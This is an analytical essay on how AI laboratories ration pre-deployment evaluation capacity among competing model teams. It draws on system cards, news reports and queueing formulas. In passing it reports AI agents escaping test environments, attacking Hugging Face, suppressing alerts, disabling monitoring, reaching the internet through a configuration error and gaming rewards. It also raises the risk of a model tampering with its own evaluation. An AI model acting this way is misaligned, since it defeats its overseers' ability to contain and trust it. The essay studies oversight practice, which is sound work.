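# Allocating scarce pre-deployment evaluation capacity among competing model teams

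## What is being shared, and what each team wants from it

Pre-deployment evaluation is the testing an AI laboratory does on a model before releasing it. The laboratory's evaluators look for dangerous capabilities, such as skill in designing biological weapons or breaking into computer networks. They also look for misbehaviour by the model and weak points in its safeguards. Their findings inform the release gate, which is the decision on whether the model can be used inside or outside the company.

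Large laboratories often have several models approaching that gate at about the same time. Anthropic's system cards, the reports in which laboratories publish their test results, came out for Sonnet 5 in June 2026 and for Opus 5 in July. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September, and it released a cheaper model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the same month. A model team, meaning the group that builds one model or product and wants to release it, may therefore find the evaluators busy with another team's model. Someone then has to decide which team goes first and how thorough each test should be.

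Laboratories write in detail about what they test and the steps involved, but very little about how they divide their testers between teams. Much of what we can say about rationing therefore comes from queueing theory, the economics of incentives, and the experience of other fields that share scarce facilities.

### From checkpoint to release gate

Evaluators test checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training, and there are usually several. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists multiple checkpoints with ordinary safety training, multiple "helpful-only" checkpoints without it, and the final release candidate. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, explains that evaluators want helpful-only checkpoints because safety training hides capabilities that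 an attacker could recover by tricking or retraining the model. Some checkpoints of Opus 4.6 did better on biological and chemical tests and others on cyber or autonomy tests, so Anthropic took the highest score any checkpoint reached. This is a cautious way to read the results, but testing several checkpoints multiplies the number of runs.

Automated tests take the fewest human hours. A program gives the model a fixed set of tasks and scores the answers. According to the Frontier Model Forum, comparing a new model with older ones mostly this way takes days. The tests do take computing power, because a model can succeed at a long task on one attempt and fail on the next, so tasks have to be repeated. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a public test of command-line work, Anthropic ran 89 tasks 15 times each, for a total of 1,335 trials, with each task in its own isolated container. Terminal-Bench measures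 general skill rather than danger, but Anthropic also sampled each checkpoint repeatedly in its other tests of models acting as agents.

Those isolated containers are themselves a resource, because a model with strong hacking skills needs a test environment that it cannot break out of. OpenAI ran short of these environments in the summer of 2026. After its agents breached the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI raised its security requirements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported in August that some training and evaluation of its Astra model met the new standard, while a significant number of workloads stayed paused until engineers could move them to better environments. Monitoring an activity added an estimated 20% to the computing power it required. Monitoring also took staff attention, because OpenAI expected staff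 to pause the work if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the secured environments first, a rare public example of a laboratory prioritizing uses of a resource its teams share.

The work that follows the automated tests needs specialists. In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a model or its safeguards fail. In an uplift trial, volunteers attempt a task with the model's help while a control group attempts it without, and the difference between the groups measures what the model contributes. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that testing whether a model removes a specific obstacle to serious harm takes from a few days to a couple of weeks after the evaluators receive the candidate, and longer if the first findings are worrying. It describes full simulations of a threat, such as having novices attempt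 the laboratory steps of a biological attack, as extremely resource intensive and perhaps not feasible for every model.

Expert work becomes more important as models improve, because automated tests stop distinguishing between them. Anthropic could rule out that a model had reached its next threshold for automated AI research if the model scored below certain benchmark levels, but Opus 4.6 had roughly reached those levels. The company relied instead on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed the model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher. The model had also saturated all the company's cyber tests, so harder ones were needed. Building new tests takes time from the same evaluators who run them.

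Safeguard tests come next or run at the same time. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share the same model weights but have different safeguards. Anthropic tested the more permissive version to measure underlying capability and the stricter one to see what an ordinary user would encounter. Staff and outside testers then tried to get past the cyber safeguards. A laboratory can measure raw capability before its filters are ready, but it cannot learn whether its filters work until they are nearly final. Safeguard testing therefore tends to happen close to the model team's intended launch date.

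An outside assessor, an independent organisation with access to test a laboratory's models or safeguards, adds staff but also takes up some of the laboratory's own staff time. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes an arrangement of November 2026 under which OpenAI gives Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire checkpoints, source code and training data. The four also hold discussions with the researchers and engineers who did the work, which takes up those employees' time.

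Then people have to read the results. At Anthropic, the Bio and Cyber teams and a new team called Takeoff Intel tested Opus 4.6 and wrote up their findings. A separate Alignment Stress Testing team criticised the report, and the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decided what level of protection the model required. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review that a model needs before it moves from research to employee use, and another before it is released to the public. A company advisory group, overseen by a board committee, may review these decisions. So a model may return to the same reviewers when they are already reviewing another team's model. OpenAI acknowledges that its strengthened requirements slow its releases.

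### Why more of one resource does not make up for another

Evaluation capacity has five parts: testers' hours, computing power, secure test environments, calendar time and reviewers' attention. These are poor substitutes for one another, so a laboratory cannot simply put a price on the total and buy more.

The most obvious shared resources are computing power and expertise. The closest machine substitute for a biosecurity specialist is an AI judge, a model that grades another model's answers. In November 2026 Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, summarised Anthropic's warnings that such judges may overlook harmful information, favour longer answers, and may pass a response as safe because it opens with a warning, even if it then gives the dangerous detail. The same article reports that a model judging AI safety research proposals agreed with experienced researchers in 60 per cent of cases.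 Judging proposals is a different job from judging a virology answer, so the figure is only suggestive. People also have to write the criteria an AI judge uses, and Anthropic recommends bringing in psychologists, biologists or political scientists, depending on the risk, to describe what a harmful answer would look like.

Experts in different fields cannot replace each other. A pathogen specialist cannot run a network-intrusion test when the cyber testers are busy. A laboratory can have idle processors and free cyber staff and still delay a release because two models need the same few biologists in the same two weeks.

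Models can replace some human labour in evaluation. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that was testing the model, to analyse results and to fix faults "under time pressure". This saved human hours, but it could also have let a misaligned model tamper with its own evaluation. Anthropic thought the risk insignificant in this case because it had found no sign of coherent dangerous goals in the model, but it expected the problem to grow as models improve and schedules stay tight.

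Calendar time is the hardest part to replace, because evaluators cannot test a checkpoint that does not exist yet. They can use a quiet month to build new tests, but not to test a model that finishes training later. Testing an earlier checkpoint helps only if the final model closely resembles it. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers are trying to test earlier checkpoints and use automated measurements to confirm that later changes stay within bounds, but that the technique is not yet reliable.

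Apollo Research had too little time to design experiments for Opus 4.6, and more processors would not have fixed this. It received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, and the model came out on 5 February. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. The dates come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, for which miclchen collected published dates with an AI model's help and some manual checking.

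### An early slot, but not always a deep test

A team that asks for evaluation is asking for both a slot and depth, which are easily confused. The slot is the period in which evaluators work on the team's model, and depth is how much testing the model receives in that period. A one-week slot may include only automated tests, or it may also include three days with outside virologists. Greater depth usually makes the slot longer, though extra staff can sometimes prevent this. Nobody knows the final length in advance, because a worrying result on day four calls for more work on day five.

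Nearly every team wants an early slot. Each week of waiting has a delay cost, which is the team's loss from releasing a week later, measured in money or some other stated unit. Examples are lost sales, a customer who signs with a competitor, and engineers who cannot move on. The team knows this cost better than the evaluators do, so it has a reason to exaggerate if it can move up the queue by claiming urgency without penalty. People who schedule operating theatres or telescope time know this problem well.

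Teams have less reason to want deep testing, because a deeper test can find a problem. The finding may lead to more safeguards, a narrower release or a delay; OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. For a team with a launch date, the last few days of testing bring in no sales and may turn up bad news. The team therefore has reason to overstate its urgency and understate its model's risk. In ordinary rationing, an administrator can assume that claimants want more of the good, treat every request as inflated and trim it. Trimming every request for testing by a fifth would cut the tests of teams that had already asked for too little.

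A team would understate risk mostly by describing its model as a small step. The Frontier Model Forum notes that models with only incremental improvements may go through a streamlined assessment, and some laboratories have formal tiers that work the same way. To identify the training runs that need more assessment, research and assessment staff look at whether the company plans a major launch, whether the run includes significant changes of architecture or algorithm, and how much computing power it will use. The model team knows all of this first. Computing use is hard to misstate because it leaves a record, and so are benchmark scores because the tests are easy to rerun. A team can more easily understate the likely effect of a new training method, since that is a matter of opinion.

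A team can also influence its results less visibly, through the help it gives evaluators, who depend on the people who trained a model to show them how to get the best performance from it. On one automated test of Opus 4.6, an experimental scaffold (the software around a model that lets it use tools and take many steps) produced more than twice the performance of Anthropic's standard one. Nothing suggests that anyone withheld the experimental scaffold, but the gap shows how far an evaluation can underestimate a model's capability when a team, through haste or self-interest, doesn't share its best methods.

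All this is deduced from incentives rather than observed behaviour, and it probably overstates the conflict. People on model teams may care about safety for its own sake, and they share in the damage if a model does harm after release. Some kinds of deeper testing also help to sell the product. Because Fable 5.1 has stronger cyber skills, Anthropic set its filters with a wide margin, so they block some harmless requests while the company works on making them more accurate. A team in that position would welcome more testing of the filters, since better filters would annoy fewer customers, but it might be much less keen on another week of testing for dangerous skills. Developers do seem to take the pressure seriously. According to the Frontier Model Forum, most keep assessment teams separate from development teams, and some also separate the assessors from the final decision-makers, so that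 the technical experts are not directly subject to "project pressures".

### Three teams and one group of evaluators

In an invented example, one evaluation group serves three model teams and tests one model at a time. All three checkpoints are ready on the same day, and each team's delay cost accumulates until its own test ends.

| Team (invented) | What it builds | Testing needed | Cost of each week's delay |
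|---|---|---|---|
| A | A frontier model | 4 weeks | $40 million |
| B | A small model | 1 week | $15 million |
| C | An agent product | 2 weeks | $24 million |

No laboratory supplied these figures, but the pattern is realistic enough, including the need to evaluate the small model. Anthropic gave Sonnet 5 its own risk evaluations and external testing, even though it found that the model trailed its larger models in almost all cases.

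Even if each team had the evaluators to itself from the first day, delay from testing would cost A $160 million, B $15 million and C $48 million, or $223 million in total. Any further cost comes from teams waiting for one another and depends on the order of the tests. A simple rule gives the cheapest order.

C faces both temptations. If it is tested right after A instead of right before, it waits four more weeks and loses another $96 million, so a convincing story about urgency is worth up to that much to C. If C can persuade the evaluators that its product is a minor update that needs one week of testing instead of two, it saves $24 million wherever it is in the queue. A and B also gain if they are behind C, so neither has a financial reason to object to the shorter test.

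The example leaves out several complications. Real tests overrun when they find something, checkpoints arrive late, and a week's delay may hurt a team far more just before a competitor's launch than in a quiet month. Every model in the example also passes, whereas real teams are wary of deeper testing because their model might fail.

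## How short evaluation capacity is at AI laboratories

Evaluation capacity is scarce at a laboratory when one more week of one evaluator's work would change a finding or a release date. If the extra week would only make the report longer, without changing either, the laboratory has enough capacity. Busy evaluators are not sufficient evidence of a shortage, because evaluators can always find a use for another week.

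Nobody knows a test's result in advance, so "would change" has to mean "has a real chance of changing". A week of red-teaming with a one-in-ten chance of exposing a serious fault is worth having, even though it will usually turn up nothing. Whoever does the red-teaming also needs the right expertise.

Some doubts about a model have causes that more evaluators or testing time would not remove. Anthropic was less sure than it wanted to be that Opus 4.6 fell below its next threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, partly because restrictions on access to information limited its understanding of who might attack and which capabilities they would need.

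### Launch deadlines and other teams' models

Suppose team C from the invented example needs two weeks of testing, but management has promised customers the product in ten days. C would be just as short of testing time if it were the only model team in the company. If C instead has no fixed launch date, but the evaluators will be busy with A's frontier model for the next four weeks, the shortage comes from another team's use of the evaluators.

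An outsider may struggle to tell these cases apart. One way to separate them is to ask what would happen if the laboratory had no other models. If C's evaluators would still have only ten days, the launch date is the cause, but if they could start a month earlier, the cause is A's model.

The cause of a shortage affects where the damage appears. A team that waits for its evaluation slot releases late, which everyone can see, while a team with a fixed date releases on time after a shallower test, and the damage is the problems nobody found. A laboratory that never misses a launch date may therefore be shorter of capacity than one that often does. The remedy also depends on the cause. A priority rule can help when teams compete for evaluators, but it does nothing for a lone team that has ten days to do two weeks of work. That team needs a later launch, an earlier start or more testers.

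Deadlines and queues can also combine to shorten testing. If evaluators overrun on model A and model C's deadline does not move, C loses days of testing because of A, although C's evaluators will notice only the deadline.

Most public evidence concerns deadlines. Testers sometimes tell reporters how many days they had, but they seldom say publicly which model their colleagues were testing the week before.

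### Six months for GPT-4, days for o3

The best-known report on testing time dates from April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models. According to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter, who described less thorough testing and fewer resources. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* contrasts the six months of testing for GPT-4, released in 2023, with the days that testers had for o3, a newer and more capable model. The sources attributed the hurry to competition with Meta, Google and xAI, and none is reported to have blamed another OpenAI team, so this shortage was caused by launch deadlines.

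The difference between six months and a few days does not by itself show how much the amount of testing changed, because a testing window measures calendar time and leaves out the number of testers. Twenty people working for one week supply 20 tester-weeks, nearly as many as the 26 or so that one person supplies in six months. In principle, OpenAI could have done nearly as much work in a much shorter window by adding testers. The sources complained of fewer resources, which suggests that it did not, but they gave no staffing figures. Some work also can't be sped up by adding people, as when an evaluator has to see one result before designing the next experiment.

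The report's most concrete complaint was that OpenAI seemed to have left out a test. The company had committed to customised tests for misuse, such as help with biological weapons. In these, evaluators fine-tune the model, or train it further on specialised data, to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. The work needs custom datasets and outside experts. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had done it only on older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini, a smaller model, gave a fine-tuning result for the older GPT-4o and none for newer models. The missing results may reflect a shortage of evaluation capacity, but OpenAI may also have had the people and thought the test unnecessary.

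Johannes Heidecke, who led safety systems at OpenAI, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said automated testing had made the process more efficient, and pointed out that no standard requires developers to fine-tune a model for testing. This answer is partly plausible, since automated tests take much less time than manual ones. But automation cannot explain the fine-tuning gap, because time saved on some tests should have left more for the rest. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who thought stronger models called for more caution and described the haste as reckless.

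A former technical employee called it bad practice to test an intermediate checkpoint and then release a later one, while OpenAI said the checkpoints it tested were nearly identical to the final models. Testing early doesn't by itself show haste. Anthropic also tested early checkpoints of Opus 4.6, but it reports results for the final version unless it specifies otherwise. Early testing becomes a problem when it replaces testing of the final model and nobody has checked what changed in between.

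### More releases and more to test in 2026

Anthropic released at least seven models or pairs of models between 5 February and the end of September 2026, less than six weeks apart on average. The first was Opus 4.6 and the last was Sonnet 5.5. Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and the pair Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 came out over the summer, and the company also published system cards for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. The count leaves out Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in the Opus 4.8 card as its most capable model. OpenAI and Google may release models more or less often.

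The number of releases is a poor measure of workload because some models need less testing than others. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview, which is easier to support when a stronger model has already been tested. But such a model can still require new tests. The evaluators ran some cyber benchmarks on Opus 4.8 that had not appeared in any earlier system card.

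The count makes it likely that successive models overlap in testing. Anthropic evaluated checkpoints of Opus 4.6 throughout training as well as at the end. If it treats other large models the same way, and if their training lasts longer than the six weeks between releases, its evaluators must often be testing several models at once. This is an inference from release dates, which don't show whether anyone had to wait.

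Anthropic was unusually frank about time pressure in its description of the Opus 4.6 evaluation. It admitted that staff who were short of time used the model to repair its own tests, and it warned that "development timelines remain compressed" and that teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. An error in such a change could corrupt a finding without causing a delay. Anthropic also called its safety evaluation of the model its most comprehensive yet, but evaluators can do more work than ever and still be short of time, because there is more to test and the older tests no longer suffice.

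If another tester-week had changed any finding about Opus 4.6, it would most likely have been the judgement on automated AI research. Nobody in the company's staff survey thought the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher with the tools available then or soon, but some thought it would already be close with sufficiently powerful scaffolding. An experimental scaffold had more than doubled the model's score on one test, so a few more weeks spent improving scaffolds might have changed some of those opinions.

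The practical effect would probably have been small, though. A model above the threshold needs a particular level of security, which Opus 4.6 already had. It also needs a written case that identifies the risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explains how the company has reduced them. Anthropic had prepared a report on sabotage risk so that it would not have to depend on such a subjective judgement, and published it on 10 February, five days after the model came out. Preparing for the worse finding is a sensible response to scarce testing time, because a mistaken finding then does less damage.

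Outside testers had less time. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a commentary by a blogger who reviews each major release, objects that Anthropic now leaves only a month or two between models and gives outsiders only days. Mowshowitz had made similar complaints about OpenAI. He still expected that he would have been comfortable with the release if Anthropic had tested the model properly, so he is questioning the strength of the evidence more than the decision. Apollo Research's missing assessment supports him. By the definition above, it is about as clear a case of scarcity as the public record offers, because more time would probably have produced a finding.

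### Robinson's account of the launch cycle

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its framework for managing severe risks and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models. He described the company's pace in general terms in an Atlantic essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", which The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* dates to 3 October 2026. His central complaint, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, is that OpenAI fails to take the care he thinks necessary as it "sprints from one launch to the next".

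Robinson was well placed to judge, because he handled the safety reports for all twelve launches in three and a half years, an average of one every three and a half months. His phrase also comes closer than most public testimony to describing a shortage that one model causes for the next, because people who go straight from one launch to another have no spare time if the first overruns. But the press accounts of his essay do not mention a queue, a test that OpenAI cut or the number of hours anyone had. He was criticizing the company's habit of releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems emerge, which a laboratory could keep even if it doubled its evaluation staff.

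He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power and aviation, where backup systems prevent a single failure or human error from causing a disaster. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* quotes his reason, that an irreversible loss of control over AI would do much more harm than any single meltdown. A second testing team that repeats the first team's test will usually confirm the result, so its time will look wasted in an ordinary week. It is useful in the rare week when the first team was wrong. A manager who judges capacity by how often extra testing changed something in the past year will therefore tend to provide too little of it.

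OpenAI's spokesperson answered that the company makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. The company had done both that autumn. This shows that OpenAI will sometimes delay a launch for safety, but not how much it tested the models it did launch, which was closer to Robinson's point.

### What California alleges about testing

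California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes its allegations "based on information and belief", and the state has yet to prove them. The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed and exploitable environment without proper oversight. It says the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped the test environment. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

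The eight sources in the Financial Times report complained about too few days for testing, while the state's opening allegations concern a shortage of secure test environments and of attention from the people watching them. A laboratory could give every model six months of testing and still face these allegations.

One of the state's allegations is that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes protections while it experiments with its models. This is a standard part of evaluation, because evaluators need unprotected models to measure hidden capabilities. But once a model's own restraints are removed, only the test environment and monitoring can keep it from reaching the internet, so the case for testing such models depends on having enough of both.

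Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta as calling the attack one of 80 known incidents and the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The suit also accuses OpenAI of misleading consumers about its efforts to test models safely.

OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri responded that the suit appeared to single out his company over a challenge every major laboratory has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said that since July OpenAI had, among other steps, published technical and independent reports, strengthened safeguards and set up a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. The company had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated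 test environments and significantly more investment in stopping misbehaviour quickly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Neither response really disputes that the July environment was inadequate, and the disagreement is about whether OpenAI should have known.

Bonta also cited OpenAI's own disclosures. In early October the company reported that agents working inside it had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and about a month later it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. If that holds, each test of a stronger model will need more human attention. Reuters reports that California wants a court order requiring OpenAI to develop and test its models safely. Such an order might also strain evaluation capacity. Stricter containment would make the tests safer, but it would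 probably reduce the number OpenAI could run at once until the company built more secure environments and hired people to monitor them.

### What automation has relieved, and what still waits for experts

OpenAI's 2025 reply that automation makes testing more efficient is more convincing in 2026, because programs now run and score most of the repetitive tests. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic used automated audits to check the model's behaviour across thousands of transcripts, far more than a few specialists could read between releases. Mowshowitz reads most of the Opus 4.6 card as Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision, even where people had noticed something odd. Automation has reduced the evaluators' workload there, but a person still has to decide whether to trust the results.

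The biological tests show the limits of evaluation capacity. The card reports at least nine sets of results, four of which depend on people: two uplift trials, red-teaming by experts, and red-teaming with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. The human tests can also give a different result from the others. Opus 4.6 did better than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, across a suite of biology tasks covering knowledge, reasoning and practical skills. But in an expert uplift trial it was slightly less helpful, and the people using it made slightly more critical errors. Those errors produced laboratory protocols that would not work, which was Anthropic's main reason for concluding that the model had not crossed the threshold. An evaluator with only the task scores would have judged Opus 4.6 more dangerous than Opus 4.5 and might have concluded that it had crossed the threshold.

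Cyber testing also still has to wait for experts, although it looks easier to automate because a program can check whether an attack succeeded. Opus 4.6 solved nearly all the tasks in Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises, when it had 30 attempts at each. It scored 66% on another benchmark, CyberGym, with a single attempt. The CyberGym score seems to leave room for improvement, but Anthropic considered all its cyber tests saturated and said they could no longer track progress. Its staff had seen abilities that the tests did not capture.

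A laboratory can automate most of its testing and still become shorter of evaluation capacity if it releases more models and the expert work gets no faster. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model needs two weeks of automated tests followed by two weeks of expert work. Making the automated tests ten times faster cuts the total from 4 weeks to 2.2, and speeding them up further cannot bring it below two. If the laboratory then releases twice as many models, its experts have twice as much work as before, while the automated tests take a fifth as long in total as they used to.

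Machine labour also costs money, and public figures for evaluation are hard to find. ITPro reports that OpenAI's researchers each spend around $600 a day on AI tokens, the units of text by which companies price a model's work, and that some use more than $7,000 worth. Those figures accompany a surge in programming by AI agents and do not isolate evaluation, so they give only a rough idea of what it might cost to have a model do a tester's programming. At the lower figure, five days of help would cost $3,000, which is trivial compared with the delay costs in the invented example. If money were the only obstacle, a laboratory would readily buy the help.

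### No published queue

None of these documents describes a queue or a rule for allocating evaluation capacity between model teams. Anthropic's account of the decision to release Opus 4.6 names the teams that test the model, the team that criticises their work and the two people who make the final decision, but it does not explain how those people divide their time when another model needs them too. OpenAI's replies to the Financial Times, Robinson and California do not describe a rule either. When OpenAI moved workloads to secure environments in August, it publicly prioritised safety and alignment work over other kinds of work, but did not say which team's model came first.

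Laboratories may well have private rules for allocating evaluation capacity, or they may let managers decide case by case. The overlap between Anthropic's releases makes competition for testers likely, but it doesn't show that this competition has delayed a model or made a test less thorough. To settle the question, a laboratory would need to publish when each model was ready for testing, when the evaluators started, and what they were working on in between.

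## What one team's delay costs the others

When one team occupies the evaluators, the teams waiting behind it release later. The loss to those teams is an external delay cost. The team in front does not bear it and may not know how large it is.

The cost of one team's test to the others depends on which teams are waiting. In the invented example of three teams, A's four-week test costs B and C $156 million if A goes first, because B loses $15 million and C loses $24 million in each of those weeks. If A goes last, its test costs them nothing. If B goes first, its one-week test costs A and C $64 million even though its model is small. That is more than four times what B itself loses in that week. No team is at fault for these costs, since one of them has to go first.

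### A late checkpoint

Suppose A has the first slot, but its checkpoint arrives two weeks late and the evaluators keep the slot open. A releases two weeks later than planned and loses $80 million. B and C also start two weeks later, regardless of which goes next, and together lose 2 × ($15 million + $24 million) = $78 million. The company loses $158 million, and A bears only about half of it.

This matters when A could have avoided being late. If $100 million of extra computing power would have produced the checkpoint on time, A would refuse to buy it because A would save only $80 million, even though the purchase would leave the company as a whole $58 million better off. Even an unselfish team could make this mistake, because it may not know what a week costs C. A laboratory could make late teams forfeit their slots, or charge them for delay, to bring A's calculation closer to the company's.

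The $78 million is also pure waste, because B and C lose it while the evaluators are idle and C's two-week test would have fitted exactly into the gap. The $156 million, by contrast, is lost while the evaluators are testing A's model.

### A steady stream of models

In the three-team example, the queue disappears once the evaluators have tested all three models. A laboratory that keeps developing models may never clear its queue, so one team's test can delay models that do not exist yet. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a standard model for calculating such delays, called the single-server queue.

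One group of evaluators tests one model at a time, in order of arrival. Models arrive at random, independently of one another, at an average rate of λ per week. Test lengths average S weeks and follow an exponential distribution, in which short tests are common and a few are very long. Under this distribution, a test that has already run for three weeks has, on average, as much time left as one that has just begun. The evaluators are busy for a fraction ρ = λS of the time. If tests average two weeks and 0.4 models arrive per week, they are busy 80% of the time.

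Let T be the average time a model spends waiting and under test, and N the average number of models present. A new arrival finds N models ahead of it on average. Each needs another S weeks, including the one already under test, and then the new model needs its own S weeks:

T = NS + S

The number present depends on how long each one stays. If 0.4 models arrive per week and each stays for ten weeks, there are four present on average. In general N = λT, a result known as Little's law. Substituting it gives T = ρT + S, and so:

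T = S / (1 − ρ)

If each test takes two weeks and evaluators are busy 80% of the time, a model takes 10 weeks to get through evaluation, eight of them spent waiting. If evaluators are busy only 50% of the time, it takes four weeks.

To find the external delay cost, count the time that all models spend in the system. One model spending one week there is a model-week, so each calendar week adds N model-weeks, and N = λS / (1 − λS). The derivative of N with respect to λ gives the model-weeks that one more submission adds, which is S / (1 − ρ)². At 80% busy this comes to 50. The extra model accounts for 10 of them itself, and the other 40 fall on other teams:

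External delay = S / (1 − ρ)² − S / (1 − ρ) = ρS / (1 − ρ)²

| Evaluators busy | Models arriving per week | Weeks waiting and under test | Model-weeks one more submission costs others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 4 | 4 |
| 80% | 0.40 | 10 | 40 |
| 90% | 0.45 | 20 | 180 |

When evaluation capacity goes from 50% to 80% busy, a team's own time becomes two and a half times as long, but the delay it causes others becomes ten times as long. The 40 model-weeks equal a two-week delay for each of 20 later models. At 0.4 arrivals per week, 20 models take almost a year to arrive, so a team that submits an experimental product and then abandons it could still be delaying its colleagues many months later.

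This formula only roughly fits a laboratory with few, planned releases, where managers choose many of the dates and can space them out. Anthropic's seven or so releases in about 34 weeks would keep a single group busy about 40% of the time if each needed two weeks of testing, and about 80% if each needed four. If a model arrived exactly every two and a half weeks and every test took exactly two, the evaluators would still be busy 80% of the time, but no model would wait. If arrivals stayed random and only the test length were fixed, the average wait would fall from eight weeks to four.

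So the waiting comes from irregularity as well as workload. Planning removes some of the irregularity, but checkpoints can still arrive late and tests can still overrun. A competitor's launch can also make several teams want the same fortnight, which causes longer waits than random arrivals would. The formula gives a long-run average, but a laboratory's staff and tests may change several times before it has evaluated 20 models. Managers would also probably shorten the tests rather than let a frontier model wait eight weeks. The formula is therefore a better guide to how steeply delays rise as spare time runs out than to how long a model would wait at any real laboratory.

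The closest public account of such an overload involves reinforcement learning (RL) environments, which set a model training tasks and score the results so that it learns by trial and error. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how, by spring 2026, Anthropic was producing these environments faster than its systems could vet them. People had to judge each one that the automated checks flagged, and faulty environments began to appear faster than the company could filter or fix them. In the formula's terms, ρ had risen above 1, so the backlog kept growing and there was no stable average wait. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic does not attribute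 this to overwork, but hurried reviewers would be likely to make that mistake.

### Repeat tests and borrowed experts

A team can also delay others after its test is over. If A retrains its model to fix a fault, some of the results no longer apply and the evaluators have to repeat those tests. A full repeat delays the teams behind it as much as an extra submission would. In the 80% example, if one model in ten came back for a full repeat, the evaluators would be busy 88% of the time, and each pass through the queue would take nearly 17 weeks instead of 10.

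Late changes are often good, though. In February Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model showed signs of gaming its rewards. Any tests of checkpoints from those three days would have lost much of their value, although Anthropic does not mention any. A laboratory that penalised every late change would discourage teams from fixing the problems evaluators find.

Managers cause another kind of delay when they move experts to an urgent model. Suppose C's biologists leave a half-finished test to spend a week on A. C loses $24 million, plus the cost of resuming the work. A record of the queue would not show this delay, because C's slot has already begun.

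In the spring of 2026, Anthropic made a much larger transfer, moving roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also left model training to work on safeguards and security. Product teams paused most new features. Anthropic was concerned that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and also about its own growing use of AI agents and its fast-changing infrastructure. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. The pause was therefore partly due to one model, but the experts went to security rather than evaluation. Anthropic does not say whether any launch was delayed.

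### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

A stoppage can delay teams that are far apart in the queue. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI halted frontier-model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) explains that engineers soon restored a limited way to run code and then checked each workload individually. OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

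OpenAI's largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August, and some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September, according to *Path to Astra* (2026).

The two-week pause covered some of Astra's training, although Astra had no part in the attack. This is the best documented case of one model's incident delaying another model. It's impossible to say how many days of Astra's delay came from the attack, because on 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra might itself have critical cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that day that this could also delay the release. OpenAI admits that its stronger security caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it does not break these down by team. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training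 runs and evaluations continued during the pause, as did work on customer-facing products.

The second pause began after 20 September, when a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning and internal use of the frontier models resumed on 1 October. None of these accounts identifies a team whose release date changed. OpenAI told reporters that it would have to "hit pause" again, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026).

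An 11-day stoppage that delayed all three invented teams would cost them about $124 million. If A's model caused the stoppage, B and C would bear about $61 million of that. A pause in training alone might cost less, since a team with a finished checkpoint could keep testing it.

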